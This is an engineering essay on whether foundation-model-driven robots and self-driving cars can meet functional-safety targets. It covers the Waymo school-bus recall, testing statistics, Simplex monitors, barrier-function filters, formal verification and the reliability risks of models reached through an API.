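American drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop arm and flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. In 2025, Waymo's software could let a car drive past. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Waymo had updated the software in every affected car by 17 November. In December, Waymo recalled the cars, which for software means formally declaring a defect and its fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update was enough, so it refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

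The update did not end the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order changes, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo stopped for a bus that was loading children and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

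When the NTSB opened its investigation, Phil Koopman, who writes on the safety of self-driving cars, concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo's recall had not fully fixed the fault. In November 2026, the US car safety regulator began to examine whether the fix was adequate for 2,895 cars. Most of the known school bus violations came after Waymo said it had finished the update. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reports that Austin's schools had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's six. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March.

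The crash statistics include none of this, because no car hit anyone. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's safety chief said that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. That may be true, given the five drivers in Austin. But thousands of Waymo's cars had the same defect, whereas a human driver's carelessness affects only one car.

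The case also shows how easily a fleet operator could miss such a failure. The bus in Austin had cameras on its stop arms to catch drivers who pass illegally, and the school district reported the incidents. A warehouse has no such cameras unless the integrator installs them. The January failure involved both the remote assistant and the software, so testing the driving model alone would not have found it.

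A company that wants evidence about a specific fault has to count encounters with the situation in which that fault occurs. To show with 95% confidence that its cars break the law at fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters after the fix without a violation. The millions of miles its cars have driven on other streets don't count toward that total.

### Staging the rare cases

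Counting encounters can also shorten the test, because engineers can stage rare situations instead of waiting for them. Suppose the warehouse robot meets someone in its path twice an hour, and in one encounter in 1,000 that person is kneeling. The robot would need about 50,000 hours of ordinary operation to meet 100 kneeling people. The integrator instead puts a kneeling dummy in front of it 100 times, and it brakes too late three times. At 0.002 kneeling encounters an hour, a 3% failure rate would mean about 6 × 10⁻⁵ failures an hour, which is 60 times the SIL 2 limit.

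Staged tests can also support a narrower safety claim. To keep failures with kneeling workers below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the robot must fail in no more than one in 2,000 encounters with them, and 6,000 trials without a failure would show that. These trials replace 3 million hours of driving, but the claim uses the whole SIL 2 allowance for one situation. It also relies on the integrator's figure of one in 1,000 for how often workers kneel. If they kneel ten times as often, the risk is ten times higher.

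The trials cover only the situations that someone listed. The list may omit a worker lying on a low trolley, and even many trials with kneeling dummies would not show how the system responds to him. Ordinary operation provides evidence more slowly but can reveal cases nobody thought of, so an integrator needs both.

In simulation, engineers can repeat staged tests thousands of times overnight and safely include events such as a child running out. They can also replay real events. On early test drives, a human in the driver's seat could take over before a crash, and engineers then simulated what the car would have done by itself. In the 6.1 million miles covered by *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, the only time the car hit the back of another vehicle was in simulation, after the other driver cut in and immediately braked. The results of such simulations depend partly on how the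 simulator models the other driver's reactions.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. It reports that its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second result is better evidence, because a sober driver who kept to the speed limit would also have avoided many of the crashes in the first. Neither result shows whether the software would cause crashes that human drivers would not, because all the reconstructed crashes were caused by human mistakes.

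### Can the simulator be trusted?

An integrator has to test the simulator against the real robot before relying on its results. Braking is fairly easy to check. The integrator measures the real robot's stops with different loads and on different floors, and checks that the simulated robot, like the real one, takes 0.75 m to brake from full speed when loaded.

Camera images are harder to simulate, because the model may react to details that people don't notice, such as the texture of a simulated jacket. The integrator can photograph a scene, build the same scene in the simulator, and compare the model's output on the two images. It should also check whether the model fails in the same scenes. If the real robot and the simulated one both miss 3% of kneeling workers but in different scenes, the matching percentages are a coincidence, and fixing the simulated failures may not fix the real ones.

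The number of real trials limits what these checks can establish. If the simulator and the real robot agree in all 200 paired runs, the disagreement rate could still be as high as 1.5% by the 3/n rule. A billion simulated hours alone can't support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, because the simulator's error could be thousands of times larger than that rate. The integrator also has the fewest real runs to compare for rare cases.

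Waymo's simulator may also share its driver's blind spots, because the two have a common origin. Simulation is most useful for finding faults, since engineers can confirm each one on a real machine. Finding no faults in simulation is much weaker evidence about the system's safety.

### What carries over to a new version

Waymo drove its 271.3 million miles with many versions of its software and more than one generation of hardware. It pools the miles because smaller groups would give less certain results, and it says other research on car safety does the same. The pooled data show whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but they are weaker evidence about the next version Waymo installs. For that, the company relies on separate tests of each release and on its safety case.

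Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, and more than a third of its total comes from the first half of 2026. But the serious-injury result rests on only three crashes, too few to split usefully by version.

An integrator can estimate the minimum confidence it should have in a model after an update. Suppose it is 95% confident that the old model meets SIL 2 and 90% confident that the new model is no worse. In the worst case the two doubts add up, and it can be only 85% confident that the new model meets SIL 2. After two more updates with the same 10% doubt and no new evidence, this minimum falls to 65%.

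Much of the other evidence is about the robot and the warehouse, so it remains valid as long as those don't change. This includes the list of hazards, the brake measurements, the count of how often workers kneel and the library of staged tests. But if the new model chooses different routes, the robot may meet people more often, and the integrator would have to repeat the count.

To justify the 90%, the integrator can run both models on the same recorded encounters. Both will get most of these right, so engineers can concentrate on the few where the outputs differ. If the new model recognises 40 workers that the old one missed and misses 5 that the old one recognised, it is probably better overall, but those five misses need an explanation, especially if all five workers were kneeling. Recordings can't show how people would have reacted to the new model's driving, so the integrator should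 follow up with staged tests and a supervised trial on a few robots.

This comparison works only if the integrator knows that the model has changed and can still run the old one. The integrator can't take either for granted when the model runs on a provider's servers.

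## Can a simpler safety system contain a foundation model's errors?

Testing alone cannot show that the warehouse robot's foundation model makes fewer than one dangerous error in a million hours, and each new version of the model weakens the evidence. The integrator can instead try to build the robot so that the model's errors rarely cause harm. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks a complex controller while the machine runs, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when the machine nears a safety limit.

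Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the complex controller can be anything, including a person. Engineers can replace it without verifying the safety mechanism again, which is a large advantage when the controller is a model that its provider keeps updating.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three components: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control of the machine between them. Engineers have to design the switching rule for each use. In the warehouse robot, the foundation model would be the high-performance controller. A laser scanner and a small program would form the monitor, and the safe controller,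 or fallback, would brake the robot to a standstill.

Lui Sha, who developed the architecture, explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) with the example of sorting a list. Engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that they have verified. They run the fast one, check that its output is in order, and use the slow one if the check fails or the fast one takes too long. This works because checking a list is much easier than sorting it.

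A robot's commands are harder to check, because a monitor usually can't determine whether "turn left into aisle 6" is the right command. But it can check whether the fallback could still stop the robot safely afterwards. If so, the robot carries out the command. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example from practice. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older 747, which airlines had used for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

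Engineers must then verify that faults in the complex part do not corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it still works under every fault they have assumed. If the robot's foundation model and monitor shared one computer, an overload caused by the model could delay the braking command by a second, during which the robot would travel 1.5 m. The integrator would do better to give the monitor its own small controller with a direct connection to the brakes.

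### Why the monitor must act early

A car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 mph has not crashed yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to show that a machine can currently be within its limits without being in a safe state. A state is safe only if the controller can keep the machine within its limits indefinitely from there. Which states are safe depends on the fallback, so better brakes make more states safe.

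The warehouse robot needs 1.2 m to stop from full speed, including its 0.3-second reaction time. If the monitor switches only when a standing worker is 1.1 m away, the robot hits him at about 0.55 m/s. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot covers 0.15 m between checks, so the monitor has to switch whenever the distance is below 1.35 m. When a worker walks toward the robot at 1.5 m/s, the gap closes at 3 m/s and the threshold becomes 3.45 m.

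The monitor can only rely on the fallback where engineers have shown that it works. If they have verified the brakes only up to 1 m/s, the monitor must not let the model drive faster, even if the brakes would work at higher speeds. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to loosen this restriction for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their system switches between several fallback controllers according to the situation, so the complex controller is restricted less.

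### A speed limit that falls with distance

Simplex hands over control all at once. A safety filter instead changes each command as little as it can. Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which engineers choose so that it is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of danger. Every command must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −a h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and a is a positive constant chosen by the engineers. The condition allows h to shrink, but ever more slowly as it nears zero. A machine that only just meets it follows h(t) = h(0)e^(−at), which approaches zero without reaching it.

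For the warehouse robot, let h be the distance to the nearest person minus 0.5 m, and let a be 1 per second. When the robot drives straight toward a standing worker at speed v, dh/dt is −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ a h. The robot may approach at up to 1.0 m/s when it is 1.5 m away, and at up to 0.2 m/s when it is 0.7 m away. If the model outputs 1.5 m/s at a distance of 1.5 m, the filter cuts the speed to 1.0 m/s, but it passes a command of 0.6 m/s at that distance unchanged.

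The brakes determine how large a can be. If a is 1, the limit takes effect 2.0 m from the worker, and the robot then has to slow at up to 1.5 m/s², the most it can manage with a full load. If a is 2, the robot could keep its full speed until it was 1.25 m away, but it would then have to slow at 3 m/s², which is more than its brakes can manage.

These figures assume perfect sensors and an instant response. Suppose the scanner can overstate a distance by 0.1 m. The robot can travel up to 0.45 m during its 0.3-second reaction time. To be safe, the filter has to subtract both from the measured distance.

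| Assumptions | Speed allowed at 1.5 m | Speed allowed at 0.7 m | Distance needed for full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sensor, no delay | 1.0 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 2.0 m |
| Sensor error of 0.1 m | 0.9 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 2.1 m |
| Sensor error and 0.3 s delay | 0.45 m/s | 0 | 2.55 m |

The robot must keep much farther away from a moving worker. If she walks toward it at 1.5 m/s, the gap closes at 3 m/s when the robot is at full speed, and the integrator has to halve a to 0.5 so that the robot can brake hard enough. Even with perfect sensors, the robot would then start slowing when she was 6.5 m away and stop when she was 3.5 m away. A robot that assumed every worker was walking toward it could hardly work in a shared aisle. The filter could use each worker's measured speed instead, but then the stopping function would also depend on that measurement.

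If the worker keeps walking after the robot has stopped, the robot could meet the condition only by reversing. The integrator must decide in advance what happens when the filter finds no acceptable command. This robot should stay where it is with the brakes on.

### Filters on a real VLA

Agarwal (2026) tested such a filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*. The VLA π0.5 used a simulated robot arm to move objects near a hazard, which was another object that either stood still or moved. A vision-language model named the hazard, and a detector and depth images located it. The filter enclosed the hazard in an ellipsoid and kept five other ellipsoids, placed around the arm's gripper, wrist and forearm, from touching that ellipsoid.

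Averaged over six kinds of hazard motion, the filter reduced the collision rate from 65.62% to 27.27%. Task success barely changed, from 62.93% to 61.38%, and the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision rose from 29.35% to 50.43%. The test counts any disturbance of more than 1 mm as a collision. The rate of contact between robot and hazard fell from 53.85% to 13.17%. On a small physical arm, contacts fell from 11 in 16 attempts to 3 in 16, and completed tasks fell from 13 to 11.

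The filter therefore prevented most contacts, but not nearly enough to serve as a safety function. Better perception would prevent only some of the remaining collisions. In one of the six conditions, the arm collided in 18.43% of attempts when the filter received the hazard's exact shape and position, compared with 22.44% when it relied on cameras. The barrier condition guarantees safety only if the hazard stays still, the measurements are exact and an acceptable command exists. The filter also uses an approximation of how the arm's links move.

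Two of the failures Agarwal reports are especially relevant to an integrator. In six of 624 attempts, the vision-language model identified the wrong object, so the filter protected that object and did not account for the hazard. When no command met the condition, the software carried out the VLA's original command, which is the opposite of what the warehouse robot should do.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) got better results in *VLPSA* with a filter that covers the whole arm and anything it holds. In simulation, the filter raised the share of π0.5's attempts without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, and overall success from 49.1% to 55.5%. But in the tasks that varied the target object, success fell from 49.5% to 39.0%. Some of these attempts failed because the arm tried to pick up an object that the filter stopped it from touching.

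The filter still allowed collisions in 8.8% of attempts, even though the simulated sensors had no noise. Some collisions happened because an obstacle was never in view or a held object slipped in the gripper. The simulator's contact errors caused some of the rest.

### Should engineers trust the guard or the model?

Bloomfield and Rushby argue for trusting the AI as little as possible, because nobody understands a large neural network well enough to meet the traditional standard of assurance. A safety system that guards the AI can be simple enough to meet it. They call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guard uses no AI to perceive or act. For example, if a drone must stay within a set volume of air, a conventional navigation system can detect that it is leaving, and a conventional guidance system can bring it back.

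Designers can sometimes change the task so that a simpler safety system can contain the model's errors. An autonomous shuttle on its own track does not need AI to recognise other traffic. The warehouse integrator could persuade its customer to let robots restock the shelves at night, when the aisles are empty.

Others want to make the model itself trustworthy through training, testing and restrictions on its use. A guard covers only the dangers that someone thought to include, whereas a good model may detect one that nobody anticipated. The model can also act earlier and more smoothly, for example by choosing another aisle long before a guard would brake. Training does help, as it did for Fan and colleagues' robot arm model.

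Kim and colleagues reply that when a well-trained model fails in an unfamiliar scene, safety training provides no barrier between its bad decision and the motors. This reply is convincing for collisions, because even the retrained arm model broke safety limits far too often for a safety function, and a laser scanner can guard against collisions without AI.

The integrator still needs a good model, because the guard has to catch every dangerous error the model makes and will sometimes fail. Suppose the guard misses one dangerous error in 100,000. If the model makes one every ten hours, an average of one will get through per million hours of operation, but if it makes one every hour, ten will. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not substitute for it.

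Bloomfield and Rushby also see a use for AI in a middle layer. They compare this to a nuclear power station, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a separate shutdown system is the last resort. In a self-driving car, the AI driver might take an object for a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A simple emergency system would see an obstruction and brake hard. A second AI system, built only for safety, could avoid the hard braking by changing lanes earlier. The car's safety would depend on the emergency system, and the second AI system would make hard braking rare enough for passengers to accept.

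An integrator still couldn't multiply the two AI systems' failure rates to claim a much lower combined rate, because the systems, like separately written programs, may fail on the same hard cases.

### When the monitor needs AI to see

A guard that checks an action against a faulty picture of the world will approve dangerous actions. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Bloomfield and Rushby recount how the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and "unknown", so it never correctly predicted her path. A perfectly verified program for avoiding pedestrians would not have helped, because it would have received no usable prediction of her path.

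Some filters depend directly on the model they are meant to check. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes one that uses the VLA's attention, the internal values that show which parts of the image most influence its output. This saves computation, but if the VLA overlooks a glass, the filter may overlook it too.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception. The general principle is that the learned part and the safety part use different algorithms or types of sensor, so that they share fewer failures. Synergistic Simplex also lets the two parts exchange information, which could reduce needless overrides. An integrator would then have to show that bad information from the learned part can't corrupt the safety part.

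The warehouse robot has an easier problem, because a laser scanner can measure the distance to an object without recognising it. But a scanner that sweeps a flat plane near the floor can miss a worker leaning out of a rack at chest height. A depth camera would cover more of the space, but its software is more complicated, so the integrator would have more to verify.

### Dangers that have no simple formula

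A barrier function needs a quantity to measure, and some dangers have no obvious one. Kim and colleagues give the examples of a robot putting a soft toy on a hot stove and a robot pouring coffee too fast. In the warehouse, "keep solvent at least 10 m from welding" is easy to enforce once the robot's software has identified that the drum contains solvent and that the man ahead is welding. Tests of semantic safety show that models still get such judgements wrong too often for a safety function.

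*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports on learned filters that take their rules in ordinary language. The filters reduced collisions, but robots using the camera-based versions still collided often in tasks that required grabbing an object or wiping a surface. Versions given the exact positions of obstacles were more reliable. An integrator can avoid part of the problem by having people specify in advance what a rule refers to. For example, the site manager could mark the welding bay as closed on the robots' map, and ordinary software could enforce the closure.

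### Machines that cannot just stop

Some machines need a fallback that keeps them moving. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot had the role of the unverified controller. The monitor had to predict whether the recovery manoeuvre would still clear the ground, which is much harder than comparing a distance with 1.35 m.

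A humanoid robot has a similar problem, because it falls over if the fallback cuts its power. The fallback might instead have to make the robot step to regain its balance, or kneel. Engineers would have to verify that movement for different floors, loads and pushes. In Figure's Helix 02, a neural network controls balance, so a fallback that used that network would itself be a learned component. The standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, is still unfinished. For now, an integrator's most reliable protection is probably to keep people out of the robot's falling range. A robot 1.7 m tall would need at least that much clear floor on every side, which rules out most warehouse aisles.

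### What overrides cost

Agarwal's filter corrected about a quarter of all commands. In tests with a stationary hazard, a version of it raised the share of attempts that avoided the hazard but failed the task from 1.50% to 21.94%. One likely reason is that the VLA outputs ten actions at a time and gets no information about the filter's corrections until the next batch, so it can't plan around them. Jäger and colleagues note that filters can also cause chattering, a rapid back-and-forth in the commands.

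If false alarms stop each warehouse robot for ten seconds thirty times an hour, the fleet loses a twelfth of its working time. The customer will soon ask for smaller safety margins. Stops can also create hazards, since hard braking may throw a box off the robot.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. The robot might have one guard for aisles closed to people and a stricter one for shared aisles. The part that decides which guard applies would need the same assurance as the guards, because a wrong choice could let the robot drive at full speed among people.

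### Guarding plans as well as motion

Kim and colleagues propose separate "guardrails" for robots that use foundation models. They distinguish action safety (staying within physical limits), decision safety (acting sensibly in the circumstances) and human-centred safety (behaving in ways that people can predict and trust). A monitoring layer estimates risk from the robot's perception, planning and control. A decision gate can then reject a plan and send it back, and an action gate applies physical limits to each command just before the robot moves.

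Suppose the robot's planner sends a drum of solvent past the welder. The decision gate should reject the route. If it doesn't, the action gate will still stop the robot from hitting the welder, but it won't prevent a fire. Engineers could verify and update each gate separately, and the model couldn't bypass them. Kim and colleagues also want engineers to decide jointly how cautious each layer should be, so that the robot doesn't become needlessly slow.

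The decision gate is the weak part of the proposal. It often has to use a language model or another learned component, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can hallucinate, be manipulated and do much worse in unfamiliar conditions. A decision gate would probably make bad plans rarer, but the integrator could not say by how much, so only the action gate could support a SIL claim.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) would restrict the model's role further. It sets out a Foundation Model Assurance Stack with three "pillars": using foundation models as assistants that do not directly control the machine, testing the system, and verifying the parts that engineers can reason about formally. All three contribute to a Simplex layer that works while the machine runs. For instance, testing helps set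 the monitor's thresholds, and verification supplies the limits that it enforces.

The link between them is a "symbolic world model", an explicit list of objects, positions and relations that ordinary software can check. The foundation model helps build it from sensor data. Each learned component also has a contract, which states the conditions it needs and the requirements its output should meet under those conditions. For the warehouse robot, a contract might guarantee that the measured distance to a person is accurate to within 0.2 m if the lights are on and the camera lens is clean. If the lights fail, the component must report "unknown", and the monitor can then assume a person is present.

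This makes the integrator's assumptions visible, which is useful, but does not make them true. Zheng and colleagues accept that perception errors carry over into the symbolic world model. If the vision component misses a kneeling worker even with the lights on and the lens clean, the worker will be missing from the list of objects, and every later check, even if it works correctly, will treat the aisle as empty. The stack is a research agenda, and certifying such systems is one of its open problems. It also suits a planner better than a VLA that turns images directly into movement and produces no list of objects to check.

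### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design has a stated property in every case the proof covers, including untested ones. For the warehouse robot's monitor, engineers could prove that the robot always stops before it reaches a standing person, at any speed up to 1.5 m/s and whatever the foundation model outputs. Because the proof would not depend on the model, it would remain valid after every model update.

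A safety proof would depend on assumptions about the world, such as a reaction time of at most 0.3 seconds, a sensor error of at most 0.1 m and braking of at least 1.5 m/s². On a wet floor where the robot manages only 1.0 m/s², it needs 1.125 m to brake from full speed instead of 0.75 m, and it could hit someone even if the proof is correct. Engineers can instead prove safety for the whole range from 1.0 to 1.5 m/s², but the robot must then always allow for the longer braking distance.

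Researchers have also tried to prove properties of neural networks. A common one is robustness, meaning that a small change to an image does not change the output. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby reported that these proof methods worked only for relatively simple systems, and not for a self-driving car's object detector. They added that robustness is not really what engineers need. A model that labels a kneeling man as a sack is still robust if it gives the same wrong label to every slightly altered picture of him.

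In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues still described severe scaling problems with applying formal verification directly to large foundation models. They also described the difficulty of specifying what to verify, which more computing power won't solve. To prove that the model detects every worker, engineers would first need a mathematical definition of which images contain one, and nobody has written such a definition. Verification can therefore cover the monitor, the switching rule, the fallback and their separation from the model, but it can't show that the sensors and the model have detected everything that matters.

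### What companies have had certified

Companies now sell parts for this kind of design, and their announcements can make the certified portion sound larger than it is. NVIDIA describes its Halos for Robotics as a "full-stack" safety system. Its main hardware is IGX Thor, a computer that can run AI models and contains a "safety island", a section with its own power, clocks and connections. NVIDIA calls the island "SIL 3 capable", meaning an integrator could use it in a safety function up to SIL 3. NVIDIA also says it developed the chip's safety-related parts to the matching level of rigour, and that two testing companies, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, confirmed compliance with the standards.

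These statements come from NVIDIA and concern chips, basic software and development processes. They are not a SIL rating for a robot or for a foundation model running on the chip. The safety operating system is in early access, and NVIDIA says its robotics middleware is not yet for safety applications. The warehouse integrator could plausibly run the monitor on the island, but would still have to choose the stopping distances, write the switching rule and show that the scanner and brakes are good enough.

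NVIDIA also offers a design with cameras mounted around a site, which could detect a worker behind a rack before the robot's own sensors do. But the design relies on AI to interpret the images, so it is not an assured guard by Bloomfield and Rushby's standard.

According to Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026), the Finnish testing company SGS Fimko certified the MR-1 robot arm as a complete product to ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, and to ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls. Mantis says all 47 of the arm's safety functions reached Performance Level d, which allows the same range of dangerous failures per hour as SIL 2. The arm measures the distance to objects around it and slows down when one comes near, so it can work without a fence.

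Mantis calls the MR-1 the first fenceless, high-speed industrial arm with this certification and credits its "Physical AI". In its press release, Mantis does not say that SGS Fimko assessed a foundation model, or any AI that chooses the arm's tasks. It gives a top speed of 10 m/s, fast enough for the gripper to cross the arm's 0.9 m reach in 0.09 seconds, but not how fast the arm moves when a person is close. The certificate applies to the arm as sold, so a customer who fits it with a blade or connects it to a VLA has to assess the new risks separately.

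## Is a foundation model reached through an API fit for safety-critical use?

A monitor and its fallback can run on a small computer inside the robot, but many of the most capable foundation models, including Gemini Robotics ER 2, run only on their providers' computers. Integrators can use these models only through an API, so their robots depend on a network, a data centre and the provider's decisions.

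Suppose each warehouse robot sends the provider's model a camera image and its current order once a second, and the model replies with an instruction such as "continue", "wait" or "take aisle 6". Each robot makes 3,600 requests an hour, and a request can go wrong in several ways unrelated to how well the model recognises people.

### The distance covered during a reply

If a reply takes 400 milliseconds, a robot at full speed travels 0.6 m while waiting for it. A robot that relied on the reply to brake would need 1.8 m to stop instead of 1.2 m, and would have to detect a worker walking toward it when the worker is 4.35 m away instead of 3.15 m. To bring the stopping distance back to 1.2 m, the integrator would have to lower the top speed to about 1.1 m/s.

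The slowest replies matter more than the average. If one reply in 100 takes two seconds, each robot gets 36 slow replies an hour and can travel 3 m during each. The integrator therefore needs to fit each robot with a timer that applies the brakes when a reply is late. With a limit of 0.5 seconds, the robot covers at most 0.75 m before braking starts, but it also stops 36 times an hour, which takes up a tenth of its working time if each stop lasts ten seconds.

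The timer has to measure the age of the image, because a network can delay a reply by three seconds and deliver it just after the robot has sent a newer request. If the software matches the late reply to the newer request, the reply seems prompt, although the robot has moved 4.5 m since the camera took the image. The integrator can prevent this by putting a serial number and timestamp in every message and rejecting replies based on old images.

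### When no reply comes

A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for 0.001 × 8,760 = 8.76 hours a year, so a request sent at a random moment has a 10⁻³ chance of getting no answer. If a reactor's emergency shutdown depended on that service, outages alone would use up the whole SIL 3 allowance, leaving none for faulty sensors or valves.

The warehouse robot meets someone in its path about twice an hour. If it relied on the API to recognise people and kept moving when no answer came, it would miss 0.002 people an hour, which is 2,000 times the SIL 2 limit. An outage would also affect all 100 robots at once. Each works 5,000 hours a year, so the fleet would spend about 500 robot-hours a year without answers and meet about 1,000 people in that time.

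If a timer brakes the robot whenever a reply is late, an outage endangers almost nobody. The customer loses 0.1% of the fleet's working time, so the uptime figure becomes a commercial matter. The timer and brakes must still meet SIL 2, and the integrator has to consider what happens when 100 robots stop at once, perhaps across a fire exit, and later restart among people who have got used to walking between them.

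How a system should handle a lost network connection depends on whether it has a safe state it can switch to. An aircraft or a humanoid robot can't safely just stop, so it needs an onboard controller that can keep it operating without the network. The remote model can therefore only play a supplementary role.

An integrator could also pay for two providers, but would then have two models to test. If the providers' outages were independent, both would be down 10⁻⁶ of the time. If 5% of outages hit both, through a shared cloud company or the warehouse's only internet line, both would be down about 5 × 10⁻⁵ of the time, or 27 minutes a year.

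None of these measures helps when the answer is prompt but wrong. If the model receives a picture of the kneeling man and replies "continue" after 0.3 seconds, the reply is on time and undamaged, so the timer doesn't trigger and the robot drives on. If one reply in 100,000 is dangerously wrong, each robot receives one about every 28 hours, a rate 36,000 times the SIL 2 limit. The Waymo car in Austin passed the school bus after a human assistant gave it a wrong answer of this kind.

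### Why the same image can get different replies

Engineers expect a repeated test on ordinary software to give the same result. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output.

In practice, a foundation model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports a test in which a large Qwen model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

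The variation comes from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of its additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. A robot's instruction can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the service at that moment.

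Most scenes aren't that close, but the ones that are will often be difficult, such as a shape that could be a man or a sack. Suppose the model wrongly returns "continue" for one such image 8 times in 1,000. A single test would miss the error 99.2% of the time, and the integrator would need about 370 repetitions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even then, tests run at a quiet hour may not show how the model behaves on a busy afternoon. After an accident, investigators who resubmit the image may get the safe answer and be unable to tell whether the model has changed.

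Thinking Machines removed the variation by rewriting the server's calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the original software, 55 seconds with the new method and 42 seconds with an improved version of it. An API customer can't install this software, but a company that runs the model itself can. Repeatable output makes tests more informative, though the repeated answer can still be wrong.

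### Faults in the provider's own software

A provider can also break a model without changing its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025.

On 5 August, Anthropic's system began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. At first, this affected 0.8% of requests. After engineers made a routine load-balancing change on 29 August, the share rose, peaking at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Meanwhile, a wrong setting on another group of servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.

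The remaining fault, the most instructive for a safety engineer, was a compiler bug that sometimes made the server discard the most probable token. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related problem that happened to hide this bug too. In August they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug then appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on.

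If the warehouse robots had been using Sonnet 4, an average of 29 requests an hour from each robot would have gone to the wrong servers at the start. The number would have varied between robots, because a server that had wrongly received one request tended to receive the follow-ups too. One robot might have worked normally all month while another got mostly degraded replies. Anthropic does not say how many of the misrouted requests produced wrong answers, so nobody can calculate a dangerous failure rate from these figures.

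Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could examine. Users began complaining in early August, and the company opened an investigation late that month and deployed the routing fix on 4 September. In the 30 days between the start of the routing fault and the fix, the fleet of 100 robots would have worked about 41,000 hours. Anthropic posted short notices on a status page, *Model output quality* (2025), and published the full explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the fault began. Willison (2025) notes that earlier serving bugs had affected two larger Claude models for 56.5 hours.

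The integrator could watch for such faults by regularly sending reference pictures with known answers. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers and a tenth of those came back wrong, the integrator would need about 3,750 checks for a 95% chance of seeing one error. At one check a minute, that takes 2.6 days, far less than 30. But the integrator would have to distinguish the error from the model's ordinary mistakes, and the checks might all go to healthy servers while some robots' requests kept going to faulty ones.

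### When the model changes or disappears

API customers can often choose between a fixed version of a model and a general name that points to the newest version. A safety-critical user should always choose the fixed version ("pinning"), because otherwise the provider can replace the entire model overnight. Pinning would not have prevented the 2025 faults, since they arose in the software around the model.

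Providers also eventually stop running pinned versions. Anthropic's Opus line moved from version 4.1 in August 2025 to 4.8 by June 2026. For the warehouse fleet to test a stopping function to SIL 2 by operation alone, the provider would have to run one unchanged version for six years.

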